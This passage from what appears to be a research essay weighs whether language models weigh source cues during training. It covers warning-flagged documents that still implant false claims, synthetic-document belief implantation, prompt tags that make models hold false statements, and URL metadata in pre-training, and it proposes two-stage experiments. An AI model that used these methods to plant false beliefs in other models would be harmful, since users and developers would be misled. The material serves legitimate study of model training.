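The best defense of latent-source inference is that training had shown that the random tags predicted whether a text was true, but not that the warnings did. In the first stage of the tag experiment, 5,000 training questions confirmed the definitions with the reliable tag, and another 5,000 contradicted those with the unreliable one. Nothing in the main *Negation Neglect* training showed that documents with warnings turn out to be false. Documents that call a story fabricated and then tell it as if it were true are probably also rare in pre-training text. Members of Mayne's team consider this a possible explanation.

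The reply is reasonable, but if a cue affects learning only after many examples in which that cue proved right or wrong, the model has learned a habit tied to the cue and is not applying a general understanding of sources when it learns. Such a habit is much closer to the single link per tag in the gradient account.

There is little direct evidence for the reply so far. In an appendix, Mayne and colleagues ran a small test, training on documents with warnings about several claims together with documents that coherently describe those claims as false. The results were mixed to negative. *Believe It or Not* trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining how researchers implant false beliefs with synthetic documents, then applied the usual fine-tuning. The model believed the implanted claims just as much as it did without the extra training. But the blog post only described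 the method and didn't identify particular documents as wrong, so the result is little evidence about whether a record of such errors would help.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept statements in the prompt when they were inside a special tag. A measure of how strongly the models' internal activity represented false statements as false was between 0.31 and 0.34 without the tag, and at most 0.01 inside it. After two rebuttals, the trained models still held to the false statement in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. This resembles the control in the tag experiment where the definitions were in the prompt. The result shows that large models can learn to trust a marked statement, but not that the mark changes how much a training step stores in the parameters.

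Web addresses are a natural cue to reliability because a model can see thousands of pages from one site. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's address before its text during pre-training, but omits the addresses for the last 10% so that the model also works without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality or topic gave no noticeable benefit. It is striking that quality scores didn't help when addresses did, since a quality score is the closest of these cues to an explicit statement of reliability. However, these experiments measure how well a model learns overall, and addresses could help for many reasons besides trust. A more direct test would fine-tune a model pre-trained with addresses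 on new claims, half under a reliable site's address and half under an unreliable site's address.

The experiment on warnings would follow the original two stages. In the first, a model would train on documents about many claims, half of them with warnings, along with questions whose answers deny the claims with warnings and confirm the others. In the second, it would train on documents about new claims, again half with warnings, but without questions. Each claim should have few documents, so that the model's belief stays well below its maximum, and the final test questions should contain no warnings.

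A second version would reverse the records, so that the claims with warnings always prove true. A model that relies on the record should then learn more from new documents with warnings than from those without, while a model that relies on what the warnings mean should learn less. Gradient alignment and inference about the source both allow a learned record to carry over to new claims, so finding that it does would not decide between them. If the record carries over in neither version, even though the models answer accurately about the first-stage claims, that would suggest that implicit meta-learning does not extend from short tagged lines to ordinary documents.
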